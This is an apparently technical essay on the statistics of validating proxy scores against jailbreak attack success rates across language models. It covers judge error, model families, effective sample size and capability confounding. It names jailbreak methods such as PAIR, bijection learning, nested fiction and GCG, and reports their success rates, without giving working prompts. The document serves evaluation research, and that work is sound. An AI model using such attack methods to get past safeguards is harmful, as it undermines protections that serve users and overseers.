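*Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) concludes that, for machine-written summaries, metric improvements of the size papers commonly report may not reliably predict which system people would prefer.

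The right range of models depends on the use. Someone screening hundreds of downloadable models will meet very bad ones, so a wide range suits that purpose. A developer choosing between two versions of one model needs evidence from models that are nearly alike. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), which compares ways of ranking models rather than attacks on them, covers both cases. Its fifteen models run from the small Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-5.6-Sol and include similar models such as Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B. A security study with a set like that could report r for all the models and again for the similar ones. It could also report the error in percentage points, which doesn't change just because the range does.

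ASR also cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so different models' scores can bunch together at either limit. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the attack that two judges scored so differently succeeded on 92% to 100% of requests against each of the three target models under keyword matching, and on 0% to 6% under the language-model judge. With either judge, ASR barely differs between the models, so its correlation with a proxy will tend to be low.

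AutoDAN, a different attack in the same tests, had keyword success rates of 4%, 86% and 100%. If many models fall into two clusters like these, one low and one high, r can be high even when the proxy doesn't predict the order of models within each cluster. Choosing attacks with success rates well away from 0% and 100% on most models avoids much of the problem.

### How ASR changes with the judge, the attempts and the settings

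Judges can disagree widely about identical responses. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), two judges scored the same 12 million responses from one small model. One counted 4.4% of the responses as successes, the other counted 0.3%, and only 0.12% were successes according to both.

A language-model judge can also give different verdicts on the same transcript. In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026), two runs of one judge agreed on success or failure for 92.9% of transcripts. Four other judges agreed with that judge on 85% to 90% of transcripts, and a fifth judge agreed on 78%.

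When Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) required ten harmful verdicts in a row for a success instead of one, ASR fell by 12 to 24 points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. Making the judge more random had an even larger effect. With ten verdicts required, raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 cut one attack's ASR from 86% to 32%. Their evaluation set had only ten prompts, so these figures are rough. *MT-JailBench* (2026) likewise reports lower ASRs for multi-turn attacks when three judges must agree, with the largest drops for attacks whose original judges were permissive.

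Extra attempts can raise ASR by more than a clever attack does. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 unmodified prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. An earlier study had reported 31% for one response per prompt. Allotting attempts differently can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen and colleagues found that repeatedly rewriting a request succeeded on 64% of requests against the model Vicuna, while wrapping it in nested fiction succeeded on 32%. When they allowed the fiction attack five responses instead of one and cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, the rates became 16% for rewriting and 66% for fiction.

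The attack's own settings are a third source of variation. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran the PAIR attack, in which one language model repeatedly revises a request to get another to comply. Its ASR against Mistral-7B ranged from 17% to 69% over nine settings. A second attack, bijection learning, teaches the target a cipher and then sends the request in it. Its ASR averaged 16% over 36 settings and reached 81% at the best one, and each of the 100 requests succeeded under at least one setting.

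Not all of these shifts threaten a cross-model correlation, because a change that is the same for every model does not affect r. In the data from Nguyen and colleagues, the average ASRs of Llama 2, Qwen3 and Vicuna over eight attacks were 45%, 74% and 87% under keyword matching, and 10%, 23% and 47% under the language-model judge. The judge gave much lower ASRs, but the models ranked in the same order. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) gives similar evidence from four judges scoring the same stored responses. Their ASRs differed, but all four gave the higher ASR to the same one of two test conditions.

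The correlation weakens when a choice, such as which attack to use, affects some models more than others. In the study of attack settings, PAIR succeeded more often against Qwen3-0.6B than against Mistral-7B in all nine settings, while bijection learning succeeded more often against Mistral-7B, both on average and at its best. A proxy that gives each model a single score cannot rank these two models correctly for both attacks.

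### Independent noise lowers r

The effect of measurement error on r depends on whether the errors in the two scores are related. For unrelated errors, Charles Spearman published the answer in 1904. A score's reliability is the share of its variance across models that comes from real differences between them. The rest is noise. On average,

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability of proxy} \times \text{reliability of ASR}}.$$

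Measurement noise lowers the observed correlation, an effect statisticians call attenuation. If the true correlation is 0.9 and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the expected observed correlation is 0.9 × √0.56, or 0.67. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) notes that noisy human ratings likewise keep every metric for machine-written text below a perfect correlation.

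The formula describes an average. In any one study of five models, noise can raise r as well as lower it.

A researcher can estimate the reliability of ASR by measuring every model twice, with separate samples of requests, and correlating the two sets of results. Dividing the observed r by the square root in the formula then estimates the true correlation. Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020) warn in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* that the corrected value can exceed 1, because dividing by a number below 1 also magnifies the sampling error. More seriously, the correction assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. A team that calls its r of 0.8 an underestimate because ASR is noisy has to show that the noise in its proxy has a different source.

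### Shared errors can raise r

Proxies and ASRs often come from the same requests, the same judge and the same list of refusal phrases. An error in any of these can then push both of a model's scores in the same direction. Saccenti and colleagues derive the result. Let S be the variance of the shared error and N the variance of the independent error in each score, both as multiples of the variance of the true scores. If these are the same for the proxy and ASR, then

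$$r_{\text{observed}} = \frac{r_{\text{true}} + S}{1 + S + N}.$$

When a proxy has no relation to vulnerability and the shared error varies as much as the true scores do (S = 1, N = 0), the expected correlation is 0.5. Under the same conditions, a true correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.75. The problem is worse among similar models because the same error is larger relative to the real differences between them. If true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and the shared error has one of 10, S is 4 and the expected correlation between two unrelated quantities is 0.8. Adding more models narrows the confidence interval around the inflated value without reducing the bias.

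The judge's mistakes can have this effect even when its overall accuracy is the same for every model. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected ASR as

$$\text{measured ASR} = \text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1-\alpha),$$

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts. They describe two systems with a true rate of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time about each. The measured ASRs are 46% and 60%. Those figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 for the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 for the second.

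Suppose the proxy is the success rate of plain, unmodified requests, and its true value is 10% for both systems. The same judge, with the same error rates as before, would report 22% for the first and 36% for the second. The second system would look worse on both the proxy and ASR, although the two are equally vulnerable. The proxy would therefore appear to predict a difference in ASR that the judge's errors created.

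Judges do make this kind of mistake with particular models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses for harmful compliance, which rarely happened with other models. A list of refusal phrases has the same weakness, because refusals worded differently from those on the list count as successes in both scores.

Measuring the proxy and ASR on the same requests can also inflate their correlation. If a sample of 50 requests includes several on a topic that one model handles badly, that model's proxy score and ASR will both be higher than they would be on a fresh sample. A sample that is hard for every model doesn't cause this problem, since it moves all the points together. In the four-model study, all three metrics draw on each model's answers to injected prompts, so one odd batch of answers can affect all of them.

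The simplest remedy is to split the requests at random into two halves and calculate the proxy from one half and ASR from the other. The fair comparison is with the r obtained when both come from the first half, because using fewer requests lowers r by itself. If r is 0.9 with the same half and 0.6 with different halves, the shared sample of requests accounts for the difference.

Splitting the requests doesn't remove the judge's errors, so the two scores also need different judges. Two language-model judges may still make the same mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's error rates separately for each target model, which requires people to label a sample of every model's responses.

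### When the proxy contains part of the ASR

The proxy shares measurement with ASR most directly when its formula includes ASR or a piece of it. The two will then correlate however the models behave, which statisticians call mathematical coupling. The four invented models below have an ASR and a second score that is uncorrelated with it (r = 0).

| Model | ASR | Unrelated score | Average of the two | ASR minus unrelated score |
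|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 60 | 40 | −40 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 60 | 80 | 70 | −20 |
| D | 80 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

Suppose a team offers the average as a "combined risk score" and validates it against ASR. The correlation is 0.71, entirely because the average includes ASR. Subtraction has a similar effect. The unrelated score correlates at −0.71 with the last column because that column is calculated by subtracting the unrelated score.

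Two ratios with the same denominator can correlate even when the quantities used to calculate them are unrelated. *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value* recounts a result that Karl Pearson published in 1897. If three unrelated quantities vary to the same degree relative to their averages, dividing two of them by the third produces a correlation of about 0.5 between the two ratios. A security team would create this problem if it divided both its proxy and its ASR by each model's score on ordinary tasks.

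Ganiuly and Smaiyl define their Unified Resilience Score as a weighted average of three metrics, 1 − RDI, SCC and IIM. Correlating this score with SCC would not validate it, because SCC is one of its components. The published scores are also hard to check because they don't fit the definition. GPT-4's score is 0.871, but its components are 0.883, 0.932 and 0.884, and an average with positive weights can't be lower than all of its components. The scores for the other three models have the same discrepancy.

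Attack lists can overlap too. If ASR counts a request as broken when any of several hundred prompts works, and the unmodified request is one of those prompts, then every success of direct prompting also counts as a success for the full set. This overlap matters little for models that rarely comply with plain requests, and much more for models that comply with many of them.

Coupling misled readers in medicine for years. Several studies of stroke patients found that initial impairment predicted 80% to 90% or more of the variation in recovery, measured as the later score minus the first. In *Recovery after stroke*, Hope, Friston and colleagues (2018) showed that simple simulated data can produce such figures. They gave simulated patients random first scores on a 66-point scale, added 33 points to each score and capped the results at 66. First scores correlated with improvement at −0.90. When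 they shuffled the later scores among the patients, so that nobody's outcome was related to their own first score, the correlation was still −0.88. They concluded that these correlations were poor evidence for the theory of recovery, not that the theory was wrong.

ASR also cannot exceed 100%, so an attack can add at most 10 points to a model that already fails on 90% of plain requests. Partly for this reason, ASR on plain requests tends to have a strong negative correlation, across models, with the number of points an attack adds.

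Shuffling can also test a proxy. The researcher keeps the part of the proxy that overlaps with ASR, shuffles the rest among the models, rebuilds the proxy and recalculates r, repeating this many times. The observed r must exceed these shuffled values, not just zero. For the combined risk score in the table, the median shuffled value is 0.71, the same correlation that the invented team reported.

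## Model families and the effective number of models

Twelve language models from three developers carry less information than twelve models from twelve developers. A developer usually turns one base model into several products, often with the same safety training. Other companies download published weights and train them a little further. Models that share a developer, base model, training data or training recipe form a model family, and a weakness in whatever they share tends to appear in all of them.

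The p-values and confidence intervals in the earlier sections are calculated as if every model were an independent draw. Applying them to related models is pseudoreplication, which means treating repeated measurements on the same few units as if each came from an independent unit.

### Eight models from two developers

Suppose a team tests four models from each of two developers. A high proxy score is supposed to indicate a safe model.

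| | Proxy scores | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Family A | 40, 44, 48, 52 | 70, 74, 68, 72 |
| Family B | 70, 74, 78, 82 | 30, 34, 28, 32 |

The overall means are 61 for the proxy and 51 for ASR. Family A's mean is 15 below the overall mean on the proxy and 20 above it on ASR, while family B's is 15 above on the proxy and 20 below on ASR. Across the eight models, these family differences contribute 8 × 15 × (−20) = −2,400 to the sum of products in the formula for r.

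The differences within each family contribute nothing to the covariance. In family A, the proxy scores differ from their family mean by −6, −2, 2 and 6, and the ASRs differ from theirs by −1, 3, −3 and 1. The products are 6, −6, −6 and 6, which add up to zero. Family B has the same deviations, so r is exactly 0 within each family.

The squared deviations from the overall means add up to 1,960 for the proxy and 3,240 for ASR, so the pooled correlation is r = −2,400/√(1,960 × 3,240) = −0.95. The standard formula gives p = 0.0003 and a 95% interval from −0.99 to −0.75.

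This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it reflects only one difference between two developers. B's models have higher proxy scores and lower ASRs than A's. Once we know which developer made a model, its proxy score does not help predict its ASR. Any other score that separated the two developers this clearly, such as the price of a query, would also correlate strongly with ASR, though whether the correlation was positive or negative would be a matter of chance.

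### How alike related models are

Real families are rarely this extreme. The best evidence on how much related models have in common comes from their mistakes on exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% if they had chosen at random. On another leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% by chance.

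They then used regression to find which shared features were associated with agreement. Among the 349 models, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points to agreement and a shared base architecture added 7.6. Among the 71, a shared developer added only 2.2 points. In a third dataset, where 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, the effect of a shared developer was too small to distinguish from zero.

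On the 71-model leaderboard, accuracy mattered more than a shared developer for how often two models agreed on their errors. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average models. This may be partly because accurate models miss mainly hard questions, each of which may have one especially tempting wrong answer. But that doesn't plausibly explain how closely some pairs agree. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

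A model's outputs can also reveal its ancestry. In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) had models continue short snippets of text many times and compared the first few characters of each continuation. They used a formula from population genetics to turn these comparisons into distances, and a standard biological algorithm to turn the distances into a family tree. The tree matched the true one for five descendants of Mistral 7B whose history is public. Across 111 open and 45 closed models, most known families formed clusters. OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models were mixed together, although they come from different developers. All three had trained on versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

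Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, built a similar tree for 305 models from 153 organisations by comparing the meaning of the models' answers to 600 questions. They also report previously undocumented relationships. Counting developers can therefore overstate the number of independent models.

None of this measures vulnerability to attack directly. Helm and colleagues come closer, because they use their map to predict a model's ASR from models with similar answers. Answers to harmless prompts predicted ASR about as well as answers to a typical category of harmful ones. Models that answer harmless prompts similarly therefore tend to be about equally easy to attack.

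The same study also gives a reason not to define families by company name alone. For each of 23 models, Helm and colleagues searched 220 examples of a refused attack for the one that lowered ASR most when placed before the prompt. They then tested these defences on other models. Under the keyword judge, a defence from the model with the most similar answers cut ASR by 32.7 points. A defence from a model by the same company cut it by 28.6 points, no better than one from a randomly chosen model. Under the language-model judge, the gap between defences from similar models and those from same-company models was only 0.9 points.

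When 82 models were grouped by their answers, the best division had groups of 67, 12 and 3 models. The smallest group contained one model each from Anthropic, Inflection and Z.ai. The groups were not sharply separated, so this is weak evidence about how many kinds of model exist. But it suggests that a team should define its families by base model and training data as well as by developer, before looking at the correlation.

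### Calculating the effective number

The effective number of models is the number of independent models that would provide as much information as the related ones tested. It depends on the share of the variation in each score that lies between families, called the intraclass correlation (ICC). An ICC of 1 means that all the models in a family have the same score, and an ICC of 0 means that they are no more alike than models from different families. The ICC also equals the expected correlation between the scores of two models from the same family.

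Suppose that n models come in equal families of m, that different families are unrelated, and that the proxy has no relation to ASR. Rescale both scores so that they have mean 0 and variance 1, and call them x and y. Then r is approximately the average of the products $x_i y_i$, and its variance across repeated studies is

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) \approx \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} E[x_i x_j]\,E[y_i y_j].$$

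Here E stands for the expected value. When i and j are the same model, both expectations equal 1, and there are n such terms. When they are two models from one family, the expectations are ICCx and ICCy, and there are n(m−1) such terms because each model has m−1 relatives. When they come from different families, the term is zero. Adding up gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) \approx \frac{1+(m-1)\,\mathrm{ICC}_x\,\mathrm{ICC}_y}{n}.$$

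With independent models the variance would be about 1/n, so the related models are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,\mathrm{ICC}_x\,\mathrm{ICC}_y}.$$

Twelve models in three families of four, with both ICCs at 0.8, therefore count as 12/(1 + 3 × 0.64) = 12/2.92, or about four independent models. A correlation of 0.7 has a p-value of about 0.01 with twelve independent models, but 0.30 with four.

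| Models | Families | ICC of proxy | ICC of ASR | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 of 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4.1 |
| 12 | 3 of 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.9 |
| 12 | 3 of 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 8.1 |
| 12 | 6 of 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 7.3 |
| 36 | 3 of 12 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4.5 |
| 8 (the example above) | 2 of 4 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 2.1 |

Tripling the number of models per family, from four to twelve, adds less than half an effective model. Even an unlimited number of models from three families would count as only 3/0.64, or 4.7. Spreading the original twelve models over six families adds many more. The table also shows that relatedness lowers the effective number only slightly unless both scores cluster by family, because the formula multiplies the two ICCs.

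The eight models in the two-family example count as about two, so a correlation near 1 or −1 was almost guaranteed.

The formula is only a rough guide. It assumes that the true correlation is zero and that different families have nothing in common. The second assumption is doubtful because families share web training data. Estimates of the ICC from three families are also very imprecise, so a team should calculate the effective number for a range of plausible ICCs.

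The effective number also depends on what the researcher wants to estimate, as Bartoszek (2018) stresses in *Phylogenetic effective sample size*, a study of related species. He cites a calculation by Cécile Ané in which 49 mammal species counted as only about six for estimating a trait of their common ancestor. The equivalent for language models is estimating the average ASR of all models. Only the ICC of ASR matters for this estimate, and the twelve models in the first row of the table count as 12/(1 + 3 × 0.8), or about 3.5, independent models.

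In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) consider a company that privately tests 27 variants of a model and submits the best one to a leaderboard. They calculate that the 27 related variants inflate the winning score as much as 5 to 19 independent attempts would, depending on how strongly the variants' scores are correlated.

They also found that this closeness depends on the score. For one set of five variants, the chance errors in the scores correlated at 0.90 when all questions counted equally, but at 0.46 for a combined score that gave two tests equal weight. One of those tests had far fewer questions and so contributed most of the noise. These figures describe sampling noise, not variation between families, but similarity within a family can also depend on the score. A team should therefore calculate the ICCs from the proxy scores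 and ASRs in its own plot rather than borrow them from a study of exam answers.

### Splitting the correlation into two parts

A pooled correlation mixes a between-family relation, in which developers with better average proxy scores have lower average ASRs, with a within-family relation, in which a developer's better-scoring models have lower ASRs than its other models. A team can calculate the two separately in a few lines of code.

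For the relation between families, the team averages each family's scores and correlates the averages. This counts each family once, but it leaves very few points. In the two-family example, the correlation is perfect (r = −1) only because there are just two averages. Three or four families give no more certainty than three or four unrelated models. Averaging also removes much of the noise in individual scores, so the correlation between families is often stronger than the correlation across single models.

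To measure the correlation within families, the team subtracts the family average from each model's scores and correlates the remainders. In the example, the result is exactly 0. Estimating the family averages uses up some of the information in the data, so the eight models count as seven, and the 95% interval runs from −0.75 to 0.75. Software that treats the adjusted scores as eight ordinary data points will make the interval slightly too narrow.

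Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues (2026) did both calculations in *Auditing Metrics for Synthetic Data Utility*, which studied 21 datasets of computer-generated images in seven families. Researchers train vision systems on such images and want an easy-to-compute score that predicts how well the trained system will perform on real photographs.

| Score | All 21 datasets | Between families | Within families |
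|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS (similar appearance) | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| LoFTR (matching points) | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| MASt3R (matching points) | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

LoFTR and MASt3R count points in a synthetic image that match points in a real one. Most of their apparent success comes from differences between families. When Bartkowiak and colleagues left out a single family of four datasets, the overall correlation of MASt3R fell from 0.53 to −0.02. (They used raw counts there and logarithms in the table, which is why the starting figure differs.)

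A relation can also hold within families. Yax and colleagues used their distances between language models to predict benchmark scores for families they had left out of the fitting. The correlation between predicted and actual scores averaged 0.68 across all models and 0.64 within families, so the distances predicted score differences within families as well as between them. Their p-value for the within-family result is too low because they treated 108 correlations as independent, when these came from only nine families, each tested on the same six benchmarks with two sets of snippets.

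The main weakness of the within-family calculation is noise, because models from one family often have similar ASRs. In family A, the ASRs run from 68% to 74%. If each was measured on 50 requests, its standard error would be about 6 points, as large as the whole range. We could then learn almost nothing about the proxy from an r of zero. Cutting the standard error to 1 point would take about 2,000 requests per model.

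Even a strong correlation within families doesn't establish that the metric is valid, because models from one developer often differ mainly in size, which can affect both the benchmark score and the attack success rate.

### Permuting whole families

The counting method from the earlier sections is called a permutation test. In the example, shuffling the eight ASRs individually gives p = 0.016. But that test assumes that any model could equally well have had any of the ASRs, which is false if models in the same family tend to have similar ASRs.

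The permutation test should instead move each family's ASRs as a block. With two families, there are only two arrangements. The observed one gives r = −0.95 and the swapped one gives r = +0.95. These correlations are equally strong, so the two-sided p-value is 1, and the data provide no evidence against chance when the family is the unit.

Three families can be arranged in six ways, so p cannot fall below 1/6, or about 0.17. Four families are borderline, as four models were, and five are enough to make a significant result possible. This method requires blocks of equal size. If the sizes differ, the team can shuffle the family averages instead.

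Shuffling ASRs only among models of the same family tests whether the proxy tracks ASR within families. The two-family example has 24 × 24 = 576 arrangements, so this test can reach a low p-value even with few families. A low p-value would show that the proxy orders the models within these families better than chance, but it would leave open whether the proxy can compare models from different developers.

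### Random family effects and family trees

Linguists have dealt with the same difficulty, which they call Galton's problem, for decades. Related languages inherit features from a common ancestor, so they aren't independent evidence that two features are linked. Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, applies the main statistical remedies to two cases.

For example, Jäger tested the claim that languages with more speakers have more distinct speech sounds. Treating 1,182 languages as independent, he estimated a correlation of 0.39, with a 95% interval from 0.34 to 0.44. He then fitted a model with random family effects, which splits each language's two values into an overall mean, a part shared by its language family and a part specific to that language. The model jointly estimates one correlation for the family parts and another for the language-specific parts. The correlation was 0.58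 between families and −0.07 within them. Jäger concludes that a third factor, probably connected with geography, explains the pattern.

This method uses all the data and handles families of different sizes. A language without known relatives counts as a family of one, and a study of language models could treat a developer with a single model the same way.

A common but riskier shortcut is to regress ASR on the proxy with a random intercept for each family and a single slope. That slope mixes the relation between families with the relation within them, so a strong difference between developers can look like a relation among models from the same developer. Entering the family's average proxy score and the model's deviation from that average as separate predictors avoids this.

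Random family effects treat all members of a family as equally close. Jäger points out that this would make Spanish as close to Greek as to Portuguese. Language models in a family are also unevenly related. For example, two versions of one model released a month apart are closer to each other than a company's smallest and largest models are.

Phylogenetic methods, which biologists developed for comparing species, use the whole family tree. In the version Jäger uses, the expected correlation between two relatives on a single trait is proportional to $e^{-\lambda t}$, where t is the distance between them along the branches and λ sets how quickly the resemblance fades. The analysis estimates the correlation between changes in one trait and changes in the other along the branches. For speakers and speech sounds, that correlation was −0.04, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.02.

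Jäger's other case shows how the extra detail can help. Languages that use grammatical suffixes also tend to put words like "in" and "on" after the noun. Across 422 languages, the model with random family effects found a clear correlation between families, but its interval for the correlation within families ran from −0.67 to 0.98. The phylogenetic model estimated the within-family correlation at 0.35, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.62, so it detected a relation that the simpler model missed. With only twelve language models, either method is unlikely to give useful estimates of both correlations.

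Phylogenetic methods also need a good tree, and nobody has a complete one for language models. Companies seldom publish the ancestry of closed models. Yax and colleagues note that biological methods assume common ancestors are extinct, but their data include both Mistral 7B and its descendants. Some models also have two parents, and a tree can't represent both lines of descent. For example, DeepSeek trained a version of Meta's Llama on the outputs of its own R1 model. Linguists have a similar problem with borrowing between neighbouring languages, which Jäger leaves out of his analysis.

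A tree can be built from the models' own answers without the missing records. But Helm and colleagues showed that models with similar answers tend to have similar ASRs, so adjusting for such a tree may remove some of the variation in vulnerability that the proxy is supposed to track.

### Why clustered errors and bootstraps fail with few families

Many researchers would use clustered standard errors here, because statistical software makes them easy to compute. An ordinary standard error treats each model's distance from the fitted line as an independent error. A clustered standard error adds up the errors within each family, giving more weight to models whose proxy scores are far from the mean, and then estimates the slope's uncertainty from the size of these totals.

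The method works when there are many family totals. In the two-family example, the best-fitting line falls by 1.22 points of ASR for every point of proxy score, and each family's total is exactly zero. The clustered standard error is therefore zero, which would make the slope perfectly certain even though two families provide very little evidence.

Two equally spread families are an extreme case, but even with three or four, the standard error is computed from only three or four totals. It also tends to be too small, because the line was fitted to those same families. Some software compensates by requiring a larger ratio of slope to standard error for significance, 4.3 instead of 2 for three families. This helps, but it isn't enough when the standard error happens to be close to zero.

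The bootstrap also needs many families. Resampling individual models would break up the families and repeat the original mistake, so the researcher has to resample whole families. With two families, half the draws contain the same family twice and give r = 0, and the other half give r = −0.95. With three families, there are only ten different resamples, and seven in nine draws leave out at least one family.

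A more refined bootstrap keeps every family and randomly flips the signs of each family's errors together. Three families allow only eight sign patterns, so the two-sided p-value cannot be lower than 0.25. With four families there are sixteen patterns, and the minimum is 0.125.

### When the family difference is the signal

A good objection to removing family differences is that they may be what a valid proxy should detect. Developers vary widely in how hard they train their models to refuse harmful requests, and this may be the main reason some models are easier to attack. If all of a developer's models had the same safety training, they would hardly differ in vulnerability, and even a perfect proxy would show little correlation within the family. Subtracting the family averages would then leave mostly noise.

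The objection is right that a weak within-family correlation can't refute a proxy unless the models in each family differ in vulnerability and the study measured them precisely enough to detect the differences. Someone choosing between developers A and B would also choose correctly by using the proxy in the example.

But even if the difference between A and B is real, it is only one data point, and an irrelevant score will put two developers in the right order half the time. Safety training is also only one of many things that could explain the difference. The developers may also have used different web data or conversation formats. Jäger reproduces two correlations that other linguists published as a warning: languages that use pitch to distinguish words tend to occur where acacia trees grow, and the complexity of a language's verbs correlates with whether its speakers take siestas.

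Telling the two readings apart requires models that differ in safety training but not in family. A team could take base models from several developers, give each one several safety treatments ranging from none to heavy, and measure the proxy and ASR for every version. If the proxy responds to safety training, the two scores should correlate among the versions of each base model. If it only reflects the developer, that correlation should be close to zero, even though the versions differ in vulnerability.

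Four base models with three versions each would be enough for a permutation test. Shuffling ASRs among the versions of each base model allows 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 arrangements, compared with 24 for shuffling four whole families. The safety treatments should differ across base models, because models that share a treatment are not independent either. If all four base models received the same three treatments, the study would contain only three independent treatments, and a side effect of one could produce the correlation.

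Helm and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to this design. They gave one model, Google's Gemma 3 4B, 100 different system prompts. ASR ranged from 22% to 80%, even though the weights stayed the same. They then tried to identify the most vulnerable quarter of the configurations using ten test prompts. Their combined method scored 0.73, where 1 is perfect and guessing scores about 0.25. It scored 0.84 on the same task across models from many developers.

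Their method therefore still worked when it could not rely on family differences, although less well. However, a system prompt isn't safety training, and a single language model wrote all 100 prompts, so the prompts are also related to each other. All 100 configurations belong to the Gemma family, so the experiment would have to be repeated on other base models to find out whether the result holds for them.

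## Model size, capability and release date as common causes

Even twelve models from twelve unrelated developers can give a misleading correlation, because larger and newer models differ from smaller and older ones in many ways at once, and some of those differences affect both the proxy and ASR. A third variable that affects both is a confounder. The most likely confounders here are a model's size, release date and general capability, meaning how well it does on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning.

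### How capability can link a proxy to ASR

In a causal diagram, each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. The diagram for a typical proxy study starts with release date. It has an arrow to capability, because later models usually have more computing power and data behind them, and another to safety training, because developers change how they teach models to refuse. Capability has an arrow to the proxy, because more capable models score higher on most tests. Capability and safety training both have arrows to ASR, in capability's case because more capable models may be better at detecting harmful requests.

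In this diagram, the proxy and ASR correlate because both depend on capability and because capable models tend to be recent ones with recent safety training. The diagram has no link between ASR and the specific weakness that the proxy is supposed to detect, so a spelling test would fit it as well as a carefully designed security score.

If the relations are linear and the proxy depends only on capability and chance, the proxy's expected correlation with ASR equals its correlation with capability times capability's correlation with ASR. For example, correlations of 0.9 and −0.8 give −0.72. The product can't be stronger than the weaker of the two correlations. Capability can therefore fully explain a correlation of 0.9 between the proxy and ASR only if, apart from chance, it correlates at 0.9 or more with each of them.

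### Testing safety benchmarks against general capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly scores on published safety benchmarks correlate with general capability. The title is their term for presenting capability gains as safety progress. They say nobody had systematically examined safety benchmarks this way before.

They took 26 open chat models and 12 ordinary benchmarks, such as MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics). They rescaled every benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the benchmarks on which the models differ most. This sum captured 71% of the variance, and each model's value on it became its capability score. The scores ran from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen 1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. They then calculated Spearman's rho between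 capability and each safety benchmark. They did the same for 27 base models, which lack the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, including older tests of robustness to misleading text. ANLI, a set of reasoning questions that people wrote to fool earlier models, correlated with capability at 0.82 across the chat models. AdvGLUE, which adds typos and confusing rewordings to standard language tasks, correlated at 0.66. The same tasks without these alterations correlated at 0.62, so the alterations hardly changed what the test measured.

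The results for jailbreaks were different. Ren and colleagues scored jailbreaks by the share of attacks that failed, so that a higher number always meant a safer model. The table reverses the signs of their correlations, so a positive figure means that attacks succeeded more often against more capable models.

| Attack | Rho of ASR with capability, 26 chat models | Same, 27 base models |
|---|---|---|
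| Plain harmful request | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| Jailbreak templates written by people | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| TAP (a language model rewrites the request repeatedly) | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| GCG (a computed string of characters added to the request) | 0.28 | 0.62 |

They regard correlations below 0.4 as low. For comparison, their capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. The chat-model figures are also imprecise. The adjusted Fisher formula for rho gives a 95% interval of 0.03 to 0.71 for TAP and −0.09 to 0.63 for the human-written templates. These intervals are probably too narrow, because eight of the 26 models are different sizes of Qwen 1.5.

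In the chat-model column, ASR correlates with capability at only 0.43, so a jailbreak proxy that measured nothing but capability would correlate with ASR at 0.43 at most. This limit applies only to the 26 models in that study. The correlation between capability and ASR could be much stronger in another sample, especially one of five or six models, so a team validating a proxy has to calculate it for its own models.

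### Correlation or slope

Ren and colleagues consider the slope of the fitted line as well as the correlation. The correlation measures how consistently a score rises with capability, and the slope measures how much it rises. A safety score that rose linearly with capability from 90.0 to 90.5 would have a correlation of 1 but almost no slope. A company could hardly use such a score to present a bigger model as much safer, so the paper treats a benchmark as most open to misuse when both the correlation and the slope are high.

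A proxy with a flat slope can still be confounded, because confounding depends on correlation and r ignores scale. The score that moved by half a point would correlate with ASR exactly as strongly as capability itself does.

Some scores correlate with capability because their formulas include it. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, which many researchers use to check whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Across chat models, it had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. Its formula has two parts, one that measures errors in confidence and one that shrinks when a model is very accurate. A measure based only on the first part had a correlation of 0.20 with accuracy. Security scores can have the same flaw. If a proxy counts the tasks that a model completes correctly despite an injected instruction, a weak model will score badly even if it ignores every injection.

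### Newer evidence on capability and ASR

The models in *Safetywashing* date from 2024 or earlier, and the main analysis left out closed models for technical reasons. Later studies have tested closed models, models that reason before answering, and agents that use tools. Their results mostly show the opposite pattern, with attacks succeeding less often against more capable models.

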